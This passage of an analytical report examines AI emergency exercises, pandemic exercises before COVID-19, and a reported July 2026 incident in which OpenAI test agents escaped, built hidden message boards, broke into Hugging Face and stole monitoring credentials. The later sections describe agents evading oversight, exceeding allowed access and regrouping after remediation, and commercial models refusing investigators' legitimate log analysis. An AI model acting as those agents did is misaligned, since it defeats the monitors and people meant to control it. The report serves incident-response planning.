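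By the second turn, the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and the players don't know the agents' goals. Every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. The groups' ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. A useful shutdown plan would consist mostly of options between those two.

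All four groups also wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. All four recommended large-scale coordination, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications this would require. The other three missed a problem that could have defeated most of their recommendations, which is a good reason to run a scenario several times.

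Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery, or make the crisis worse.

The players said that they would need a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and that the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for one. The exercise therefore produced a fairly good list of what an emergency plan should contain, but it didn't validate a plan.

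### A fictional model in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Shamir and colleagues used the same method in Europe for a slower crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, and reported on them in July 2026. There were three sessions, each for a different country. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of their country's Cabinet.

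The scenario concerned FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer had public backing and money from the players' own government. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks, which is misuse rather than loss of control. In the first turn, the government still had some leverage because it could pressure the developer.

The Los Angeles attack was plainly an emergency, but in the FlowGPT scenario the officials had to decide when a growing number of cyberattacks stopped being a routine operational problem and became a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Somani and colleagues had pointed out the same gap for loss of control, and the European exercises add evidence that it delays the response. A legal threshold would help only if someone was tracking the damage. The AI Kill Switch Act, for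 example, would set a threshold of $100 million in economic damage, but a wave of separate crimes could pass that total before anyone had added up the losses.

The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model independently. They depended on what the developer chose to tell them, including voluntary risk assessments that might have been biased. They had reason to accept a reassuring account, because acting against a company that the state had promoted would mean admitting a failure of governance and facing political and economic consequences.

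The participants wanted independent technical experts and more regular information from developers. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage. The money that made the government reluctant to act could also buy it a right to that information, but the government would have to write this right into the contract before a crisis, when it still seemed unnecessary.

The government lost most of its leverage in the second turn, when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Anyone could download the model and run it on their own machines, so shutting down FlowGPT would no longer deprive criminals of the capability. A kill switch at the second developer wouldn't help much either, because the developer couldn't recall the copies.

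That left the officials with defensive measures, but they couldn't decide what to protect first because they didn't know how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were. The American players had faced a similar problem when they wanted a list of what to unplug. The officials also debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, potentially including adversaries, and international negotiations took too long to help during the crisis.

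### The CISA and IST exercises

Earlier American exercises dealt with more ordinary incidents. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, ran a tabletop exercise with AI companies. According to CISA, the scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, and participants worked through their procedures for sharing information and responding together. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies after an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government.

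A list of contacts is a modest but useful result. The exercise's broader theme was harder to turn into a procedure. The blogger josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, praised the exercise and wanted more like it, but argued that "information sharing" was too broad a problem and that organisers should ask what each party lacks and what would persuade others to provide it. This criticism is sound, because a company might report a stolen password within the hour but hesitate for days before reporting that its own model had misbehaved.

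CISA held a second exercise that September and published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents in January 2025. In October 2026 it joined two other agencies in issuing guidance that deals much more directly with loss of control, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It covers incidents in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that break its operator's controls, as well as near misses. It recommends that companies run drills and simulations of detection, response, recovery and reporting, and that they set criteria and severity scores for incidents. These criteria and scores would fill the gap that delayed the European officials, but the guidance lists severity scores among the areas that need further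 work.

Contacts and responsibilities can go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Alger reported in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that the agency was reducing its services for critical infrastructure after budget cuts. By November, CISA was also missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force, according to Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. An AI company that learned in 2024 to call CISA might now need to call someone else as well, and a new exercise would be an inexpensive way to find out.

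The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran a simulation in April 2025 that began with more uncertainty than RAND's. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how players first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. They then learned of signs of foreign interference, followed by weaknesses in infrastructure and then the possibility that China had discovered AGI. The players had to judge whether the reports were true and decide how to respond.

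Some of IST's participants played China, while others represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. A team playing a foreign government can misread a move or refuse a request, while a written scenario includes such reactions only if its author thinks of them. Using teams makes the diplomacy more realistic but the simulation harder to repeat and compare, as RAND's researchers had feared in 1993.

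One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. This is one person's impression, though it agrees with what RAND's players said in the same months. Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering all of the contingencies. His doubt is a reason to plan for tasks that many incidents share, such as contacting a data centre or checking that a model has stopped, instead of writing a separate plan for each scenario.

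### What the players can't find out by talking

Tabletop exercises are good at exposing missing authority, thresholds and contacts because these are partly matters of what people know. They don't test whether technical measures work. When a player says "we revoke the agent's credentials", the facilitator in most exercises assumes that this works and moves on. To find out whether a server stops, somebody has to send it the command. NIST's guidance sensibly separates the two, placing drills and simulations under staff readiness and tests of an AI system's controls under technical preparation, to be done before anyone relies on those controls.

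Talking through a plan can also mislead people about how they would act. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes two organisations that let CISA's testers attack them. The testers got an initial foothold in both. The water organisation quickly isolated the intrusion and shut it down, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. In a tabletop exercise beforehand, staff at both would presumably have said that they would investigate an alert, so the exercise would have missed the difference that the simulated attack revealed.

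This weakness matters more for coordination between teams than for any single task. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary on federal cybersecurity, argues that a completed assessment can't establish whether an organisation's defences and response procedures will work together. A completed tabletop exercise can't establish this either, because everyone hears the news at once from the same expert, and the people they need to consult are in the room. In a real emergency, the engineer who notices the problem may need hours to convince a manager, and the minister may be on a plane.

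The second turn of Robot Insurgency also makes the problem easier by confirming to participants that AI agents are responsible. In a real incident, officials might never get that confirmation, or might get it from monitoring systems that the agents had corrupted. The exercise therefore reveals more about what officials would want to do once they knew who was responsible than about how they would find out.

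### How much depends on the author and the guest list

A large part of what an exercise finds depends on how its scenario is written. The American players worried about attribution because RAND had withheld the attacker's identity. The European players argued over the threshold for a crisis because their scenario made it unclear. The findings would probably have been reversed if the two groups had swapped scenarios.

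RAND's own summary of the Robot Insurgency scenario also mentions the government considering a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents, so it isn't very surprising that all four groups discussed one. When they tried, they found that they lacked a list of vulnerable systems, which is better evidence because the scenario didn't require that finding.

RAND says it chose to emphasise loss of control because the danger might be very large, even though nobody knows what form it would take. Its funding included gifts from or recommended by Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Longview, all long concerned about risks from advanced AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. The choice of scenario is defensible, but the exercises aren't evidence that a robot insurgency is likely.

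Only 17 of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency exercises were current or former US officials, and 11 of those made up the entire fourth session. In the first three sessions, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The analysts had less experience of how a Principals Committee behaves when its members disagree. The European sessions had senior officials throughout, so they are better evidence about how officials behave, though the participants were still only playing the role of Cabinet ministers.

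A concern raised by all four American groups might still arise in only about half of such meetings. Even if RAND had drawn its groups at random from everyone who might plausibly sit on the committee, a concern that arises in 47% of meetings would come up in all four about 5% of the time. RAND's groups weren't random, and RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions to sharpen the discussion.

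Running more sessions helps with some of these problems. The *Infinite Potential* exercises on an AI-designed virus, reported in April 2026, involved 119 people in ten sessions, and by November the series had an after-action report on 26 games about economic disruption. Having more players reduces the influence of any one guest list, but it does not fix problems with the scenario, which all the players share.

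The best protection against findings that depend on who attended is to check them in some other way. If players say that the government has no list of vulnerable systems, for example, an analyst can ask the relevant agencies for one. An analyst couldn't do the same if players said that they would cooperate with China. Findings that can be checked are more useful for an emergency plan, and RAND's exercises produced quite a few of them.

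### Do players' choices predict real ones?

RAND's researchers have generally been careful about what they claim for their exercises. Millot and colleagues wrote in 1993 that they "cannot and do not claim" statistical relevance for their findings, and believed only that they had uncovered the main schools of thought in Washington. Girven, one of the organisers of the AI exercises, said in October 2025 that their goal was preparedness rather than prediction.

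This reply answers much of the criticism, because an exercise can reveal a missing phone number even if its scenario never happens and its players would behave differently in a real crisis. But Girven also describes the sessions as a growing body of evidence about how people reason, and sometimes falter, under deep uncertainty. That claim is justified only if there is some reason to think that people in a two-hour exercise behave as they would in an emergency.

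Some evidence from other fields is encouraging. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared ways of predicting the decisions people had made in six real conflicts. Participants who acted out the conflicts in assigned roles reached the real decision 64% of the time, while game theorists predicted it 37% of the time and people relying on unaided judgement 28% of the time.

Green's participants played opposing parties and responded to one another, which is probably much of the reason role-play did well, whereas the players in a RAND "Day After" exercise are all on the same side. Green's conflicts also included fairly ordinary disputes, such as arguments over pay, in which people could imagine what the other party wanted. No government has had to respond to a loss of control like the one in Robot Insurgency, so there is no real decision to compare with the players' choices.

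An official who orders a shutdown in an exercise also won't face a lawsuit if the alarm was false, or an inquiry if a hospital lost its computers, so ordering one is easier than it would be in office. Some players might instead be less willing to order one, if an invented crisis feels less urgent to them than a real one.

Smith and colleagues want to run the same scenario again with better-developed courses of action, and to give some players capabilities that earlier groups lacked, such as rapid attribution. If groups that could identify the attacker chose differently from groups that couldn't, RAND would have reasonable evidence that attribution affects decisions, at least in exercises. It could strengthen this evidence by assigning players to the two versions at random.

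Future exercises might also give players a finished playbook to criticise. This would come closer to validation than the first four sessions did, because an exercise can only find faults in a plan that already exists. Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that AI companies were running their own war games. Those companies could contribute the technical procedures that RAND's players had to imagine. Somebody would then have to correct any faults the players found, as governments had many chances to do after the pandemic exercises they held before COVID-19.

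## Pandemic exercises before COVID-19 and what became of their findings

Britain held a large pandemic exercise, Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, and the United States held another, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. Participants in both found serious weaknesses that still existed in 2020. Because the designers of both exercises assumed that the disease would be influenza, participants did not rehearse some of the worst problems of 2020.

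### Exercise Cygnus

British officials began planning Cygnus in 2014 but postponed it to deal with Ebola, according to the exercise report released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the inquiry Hallett chairs, gives the fullest account of what followed.

More than 950 people took part over three days. They came from the Department of Health, 12 other government departments, the devolved governments, the health services, six prisons and eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and other local bodies. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. This was close to what FEMA calls a functional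 exercise, because officials practised command and coordination without moving any patients.

Public Health England's 2017 report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand fast enough. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a lot of extra support to take them. Participants also tended to rely on memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans, but that pandemic had been fairly mild and was a poor guide to a severe one.

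A committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, but the minutes don't mention the report's main conclusion. The committee asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to correct the problems, then never met again. The board was due to finish in early 2018, but it held no meetings for a year from November 2018 and still had a lot to do when COVID-19 arrived. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was incomplete.

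### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held two tabletop exercises and a seminar before its main exercise, a four-day functional exercise in August 2019. FEMA recommends this kind of build-up. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists participants from 12 states, 15 tribal communities, 19 federal bodies, 74 local health departments or regional coalitions, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations.

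In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of bird flu and carry it home by air. The exercise began at the point 47 days after doctors identify the first American case, in Chicago. Forecasters in the scenario expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay for their help. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, but a request to Congress could take two months. Participants disagreed about whether HHS or FEMA was in charge of the wider response, and each agency sent the White House its own briefings. The country also couldn't make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and participants expected other countries to keep their supplies for their own citizens.

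Some failures were more mundane. States weren't sure which agency to ask for ventilators and medicines. When nobody acknowledged a request, they sent it again, which slowed the process further. Several state press officers missed a conference call because the federal organisers didn't have their contact details. A tabletop exercise could easily have missed these problems.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had a draft report by October 2019 and completed the final version in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. The *New York Times* described the draft in March, in a story quoted by Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020). HHS released the final report that September in response to a freedom of information request.

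The newspaper also reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons, according to HuffPost. The short time available weakens this criticism, because the first case came only five months after the August exercise and nobody could have built a mask industry by then. Britain had more than three years, so Cygnus is much better evidence of whether a government fixes the problems it finds. However, some of the American problems were older than Crimson Contagion. Earlier exercises in the series had already revealed confusion over whether disaster law covered a pandemic, according to the HHS report.

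### The findings compared with 2020

The table sets the main weaknesses against what happened. It includes Exercise Alice, a smaller British exercise from February 2016.

| Weakness | What officials knew beforehand | Position in January 2020 | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK emergency powers | Work after Cygnus included a draft bill | Mostly corrected | Ministers adapted the draft for the Coronavirus Act |
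| UK social care capacity | Cygnus participants found it inadequate | Not corrected | English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients into care homes in a month, many without a test |
| UK quarantine | Alice participants asked for a study of the options | Not corrected | Officials devised isolation rules during the emergency |
| UK mass testing and contact tracing | No exercise had tested either at pandemic scale | Capacity for small outbreaks only | The government built a system almost from nothing |
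| US leadership | Crimson Contagion participants didn't know who was in charge | Not corrected | FEMA took over coordination from HHS in March |
| US medical supplies | HHS knew that stocks and factories were inadequate | Not corrected | States competed for masks and ventilators |
| US emergency money | HHS knew that it had too little | Not corrected | Congress approved $8.3 billion about six weeks after the first case |

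The draft bill was the clearest British success. In a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020), a minister cited it as evidence that the government had acted on Cygnus. The bill was also one of the easier lessons to complete, because a small team of officials and lawyers could write it without a large budget. Expanding social care would have taken money, staff and the cooperation of thousands of care homes. If an organisation completes the easier lessons first, a count of completed lessons can make it look better prepared than it is.

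The HHS report on Crimson Contagion said that a nationwide emergency declaration under disaster law was unlikely, but President Trump issued one on 13 March 2020. The legal doubts that had troubled participants for months mattered much less once the president wanted to act. The mask shortage was harder to overcome because signing an order could not produce masks.

### What the influenza scenarios left out

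Both exercises began about seven weeks into the outbreak, when the virus had already spread widely, so participants could not practise stopping it early. This starting point fitted British strategy, which treated the spread of pandemic flu as inevitable and concentrated on coping with the casualties.

Because the scenario assumed influenza, the American participants also had tools that nobody had against COVID-19. Their stockpiled vaccine matched the imaginary virus poorly but could serve as a first dose, and some existing antiviral drugs worked against the virus.

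Hallett found that no British exercise had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns. Public Health England described an outbreak of a few hundred cases as "large scale". The National Audit Office found in *The government’s preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* that the government had plans for a flu pandemic, but not for one like COVID-19. The government had also prepared for rare, very dangerous infections such as Ebola, according to Civil Service World's *Government was not prepared enough for Covid pandemic, NAO finds*. Neither set of plans covered a disease that was less deadly than Ebola but spread widely.

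The choice of a flu scenario doesn't explain all of these gaps. Crimson Contagion was also about flu, yet its participants worked through school closures, which Chicago's health department estimated would cost the city $40 million a week. They also tried remote working and found that many staff lacked laptops or training. Cygnus could have included similar measures.

Exercise Alice came closer to what was needed because it concerned MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Its scenario had 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They asked for a briefing paper on the Korean response and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the 12 actions from the exercise but did not, and it completed neither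 the paper nor the comparison.

Together, Alice and Cygnus covered much of the problem. Quarantine came up in Alice, on a small scale, and Cygnus showed how badly the country would cope with a large outbreak. Hallett found that nobody at the health department or Public Health England had combined the findings and asked how to slow the spread of a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

*Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, tentatively suggests that years of practising for influenza shaped what decision-makers expected and left them less ready for other viruses. It would be hard to separate the effect of the exercises from that of the strategy behind them.

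### Failing to find a weakness and failing to correct it

Britain lacked mass testing largely because the people designing exercises didn't test for it, so the gap went unnoticed. Officials had known about the lack of social care capacity since 2016 but hadn't fixed it. A better scenario or an outside critic may expose a hidden weakness, but fixing a known one takes someone with the money and authority to do it.

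The share of its weaknesses that an organisation corrects after an exercise is the share the exercise finds multiplied by the share of those findings that the organisation corrects. Britain had completed 8 of the 22 Cygnus lessons by June 2020, or about 36%, counting all lessons equally and giving no credit for partial work. If Cygnus found 80% of the weaknesses, for example, Britain had corrected about 29% of the total. Finding every weakness would have raised this only to 36% at the same rate of correction, whereas correcting 80% of the original findings would have raised it to 64%.

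Holding more exercises is a poor response to a backlog of unresolved findings. British exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly revealed the same problems, including testing, isolation, border controls and hospital capacity. The American record also suggests that a shortage of exercises wasn't the main problem. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), an audit by Congress's watchdog, counted 74 interagency exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, but the agencies did not routinely examine the results together to look for recurring faults.

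Several British witnesses blamed the delay on preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Those preparations made the delay worse, but Hallett concluded that the readiness board would have missed its deadline anyway. She also blamed staff turnover, excessive bureaucracy and secrecy.

Vague progress reports made the backlog harder to see. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry he had found it reassuring that a board was dealing with the lessons. In 2020 the Department of Health and Social Care stated in *Annex A* that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward", a phrase that can include unfinished work. In June that year, 14 of the lessons were incomplete.

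### Owners, deadlines, retesting and publication

Hallett wants governments to publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, and within six months an action plan that names the organisation responsible for each step. They could withhold material on national security grounds. She also recommends a shared archive of exercise reports, a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and outside experts to challenge the design. In the United States, the American Hospital Association (2021) reported that GAO had proposed that a federal biodefence team monitor findings across agencies and recommend action.

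These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. Alice shows what can happen when nobody owns an action. Cygnus shows that an owner and a deadline aren't enough, because the readiness board had both and little happened when it fell behind. An owner also needs a budget and a superior who will notice a missed deadline.

Retesting helps only if someone has tried to correct the fault first. Britain followed Cygnus with Exercise Pica in September 2018, but Pica covered primary care, which Cygnus had left out, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. It looked for weaknesses in a new area and did not show whether officials had corrected the old ones. A proper retest would repeat the task that failed and measure the result, for example by asking care homes again how many patients they could accept within a week.

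The case for publishing exercise findings rests partly on what people say they would have done with them. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020 and learned of Alice in 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning. That is plausible, but easy to say in hindsight. Publishing an uncorrected fault in an AI system's kill switch could help an attacker, or the system itself, to defeat the switch. A company could instead give the details to a regulator and publish them once it has fixed the fault.

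South Korea is the best evidence that correcting weaknesses is worthwhile. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, it added hospital and isolation capacity and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020, it rapidly detected COVID-19 cases and isolated carriers. However, South Korea learned from a real outbreak, which creates much more pressure to spend money than an exercise report does.

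Britain has since adopted some follow-up measures. The UK Government (2025) published updates on individual inquiry recommendations in June 2025 and now records its commitments on a public dashboard. This makes delays easier to spot, though how informative the dashboard is depends on how "complete" is defined. In the United States, GAO's Chris Currie told Federal News Network that nobody had done a comprehensive after-action review of COVID-19.

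### Benefits that the reports may not record

Defenders can reply that a list of unfinished actions understates the value of exercises. People who have worked together once may find it easier to do so again, and officials who have faced a simulated shortage of hospital beds may decide more quickly in a real one. *How the nations should gear up for future pandemics?* describes Cygnus as intended both to test plans and to get health authorities used to making hard decisions.

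*Leveraging International Influenza Surveillance Systems and Programs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* credits earlier planning and exercises with helping laboratories, health workers and emergency centres cooperate in 2020. Myanmar and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations led one of those exercises in November 2019. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* describes exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Participants found them useful and valued the relationships they had built, but their feedback does not show that they later performed better.

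The Crimson Contagion report records some gains of this kind. HHS and FEMA leaders met daily and outlined how their agencies would work together, seven months before COVID-19 required them to do so. Officials from 24 of the 29 agencies invited to a virtual meeting managed to join it. According to the report, however, both agencies remained uncertain how best to support each other.

Contacts are also gradually lost as staff leave, and experience can mislead people, as memories of swine flu misled the Cygnus participants. Better relationships could help a council find spare beds, but couldn't make up for a national shortage.

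Researchers could test the argument by comparing the eight local resilience forums that took part in Cygnus with the 34 that didn't. If the eight reached the right people faster in March 2020, or made fewer avoidable mistakes, the exercise probably had benefits that aren't in its report. The comparison would need to allow for how well prepared each forum was before 2016, since the better-prepared ones may have been more willing to take part.

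## AI companies' rehearsals and the escaped tests of July 2026

AI companies have disclosed much less about their exercises than the British and American governments eventually did about Cygnus and Crimson Contagion. The best evidence of how well the companies can detect and stop a dangerous model comes from real events in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

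### What the companies have practised

The exercises Curi described in October 2026 were mainly about politics. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. They expected the public and politicians to turn against them, and focused on educating members of Congress before that happened. This might give a company more influence over the laws passed after a disaster, but it wouldn't help engineers stop the model causing it.

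Some of the companies' practice may come closer to that. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which describes a tabletop exercise. The spokesperson didn't say whether any scenario involved stopping a model, or what the teams had learned. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, which would leave the companies little time to find out whether their shutdown procedures work.

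The companies' written commitments also contain little about rehearsal. The non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, and its *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists "incident readiness exercises" among the contents of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers how the company responds to safety incidents. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before July 2026. Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2025, had senior councils review and approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold, but this does not show whether anyone practises the plan.

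The Future of Life Institute's index rates companies on whether they have held a live emergency drill in the past twelve months. This is a better criterion because a policy can mention exercises for years without anyone holding one. However, its value depends on what counts as a drill, since paging the duty team on a quiet afternoon is much easier than stopping a running model at three in the morning.

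### Switching off two models in June

Anthropic got unplanned practice at withdrawing models on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. By late that evening, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

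This is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model from the public quickly, even when another company sells access to it. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. The order covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic presumably withdrew the model from everyone because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. A drill could have revealed the need for a way to cut off only some users.

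The episode provides little evidence about loss of control because the models weren't resisting and Anthropic only had to close its customers' access. It didn't have to find copies running in its own research systems, a harder job that OpenAI had to do a month later.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off many safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that the AI Kill Switch Act would not have covered. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software, whereas Anthropic's models used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake.

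OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. The timeline below combines the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Its main sources are OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
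|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents takes place, and nobody notices |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes it offline |
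| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests; agents are back on the internet within about a day |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an attack by an unknown AI system |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC; responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
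| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face work out that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work using the research model's family; Anthropic begins reviewing its own tests and stops them |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the affected organisations |
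| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of its model |

Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack on its own systems within about five days of the first break-in. It used a language model to sort through security alerts, which helped it spot the intrusion. It didn't say what time it detected the attack, but it later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so this change suggests its weekend cover had been too slow.

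Responders had to act quickly because the agents worked fast. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. At that rate, a team that took a night to respond would have had well over a thousand more actions to investigate.

### OpenAI's decision not to stop

An OpenAI team saw the message board and noticed something wrong in late May, nearly eight weeks before the 19 July alert that led to a shutdown. In early July, the leaders handling incidents still did not know why the board mattered. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the breach, it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July alert, but the fuller account in August reflects much worse on the company.

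The decision on 27 June, highlighted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), is the most useful one for anyone designing a drill. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the alert to agents that were using an internal service to communicate and move through the network. The responders could have stopped the test without interrupting any customer's service, but they advised that this wasn't necessary.

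Shamir and colleagues found a similar problem among European officials, who had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis. OpenAI's responders had much more information, but they still had to decide whether strange behaviour in a hacking test was an emergency.

Stopping that test might not have prevented the breach, which came two weeks later from other tests, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service the agents had taken over. OpenAI had removed the flaw it knew about and revoked the agents' credentials, but it hadn't understood how the agents were working together. The agents soon set up a new message board and found another way out. In terms of the five steps of an emergency plan, OpenAI restored service before confirming that the problem was over.

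On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. An attacker with those credentials might have been able to interfere with later alerts.

OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most severe alerts. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. If someone had paged responders at 12:03 on 19 July under this rule, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

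It is less clear that the rule would have worked on 27 June. That alert was genuine, so the responders could not have shown it to be false, but the rule would have required them to pause the test only if someone had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is still developing its severity levels. It could test them by sending on-call staff planted alerts at different times of day, including some that turn out to be harmless, and measuring which ones lead to a pause and how long the pause takes.

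OpenAI is also building tools to stop a whole category of tests across the company, and a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond. It eventually wants the most severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. That would save hours in a case like this one, but it wouldn't help if someone had classed the alert too low.

OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next incident, because OpenAI improved its monitors while studying this one and knew what to look for. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in July had gaps.

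### Linking the attack to its source

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises had struggled to choose a response without knowing who was responsible, but they were deciding how to treat China, whereas Hugging Face only had to secure its own computers.

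That didn't stop the agents. They were still running at OpenAI, where they then focused on the company's own networks until 19 July. Only OpenAI could shut them down, and for most of that time it didn't know it needed to.

The two companies discovered the connection almost by accident. While investigating the 19 July alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

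Connecting the evidence took about nine days from the first break-in. Each company held part of it, and when they spoke on 17 July, OpenAI was asking as a worried customer. A drill could test this step cheaply. Organisers would give two companies different pieces of evidence from an invented attack, without telling either that the other was involved, and measure how long they took to connect the pieces.

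Another problem for Hugging Face was that safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its investigators' requests to analyse the attackers' activity, because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. The problem with the safeguards would probably not have come up in a discussion, but feeding an old attack log to the chosen model would have exposed it in a few minutes.

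### Finding every copy

OpenAI's shutdown began with stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to communicate. By the end of that day, OpenAI had blocked anyone from restarting ExploitGym.

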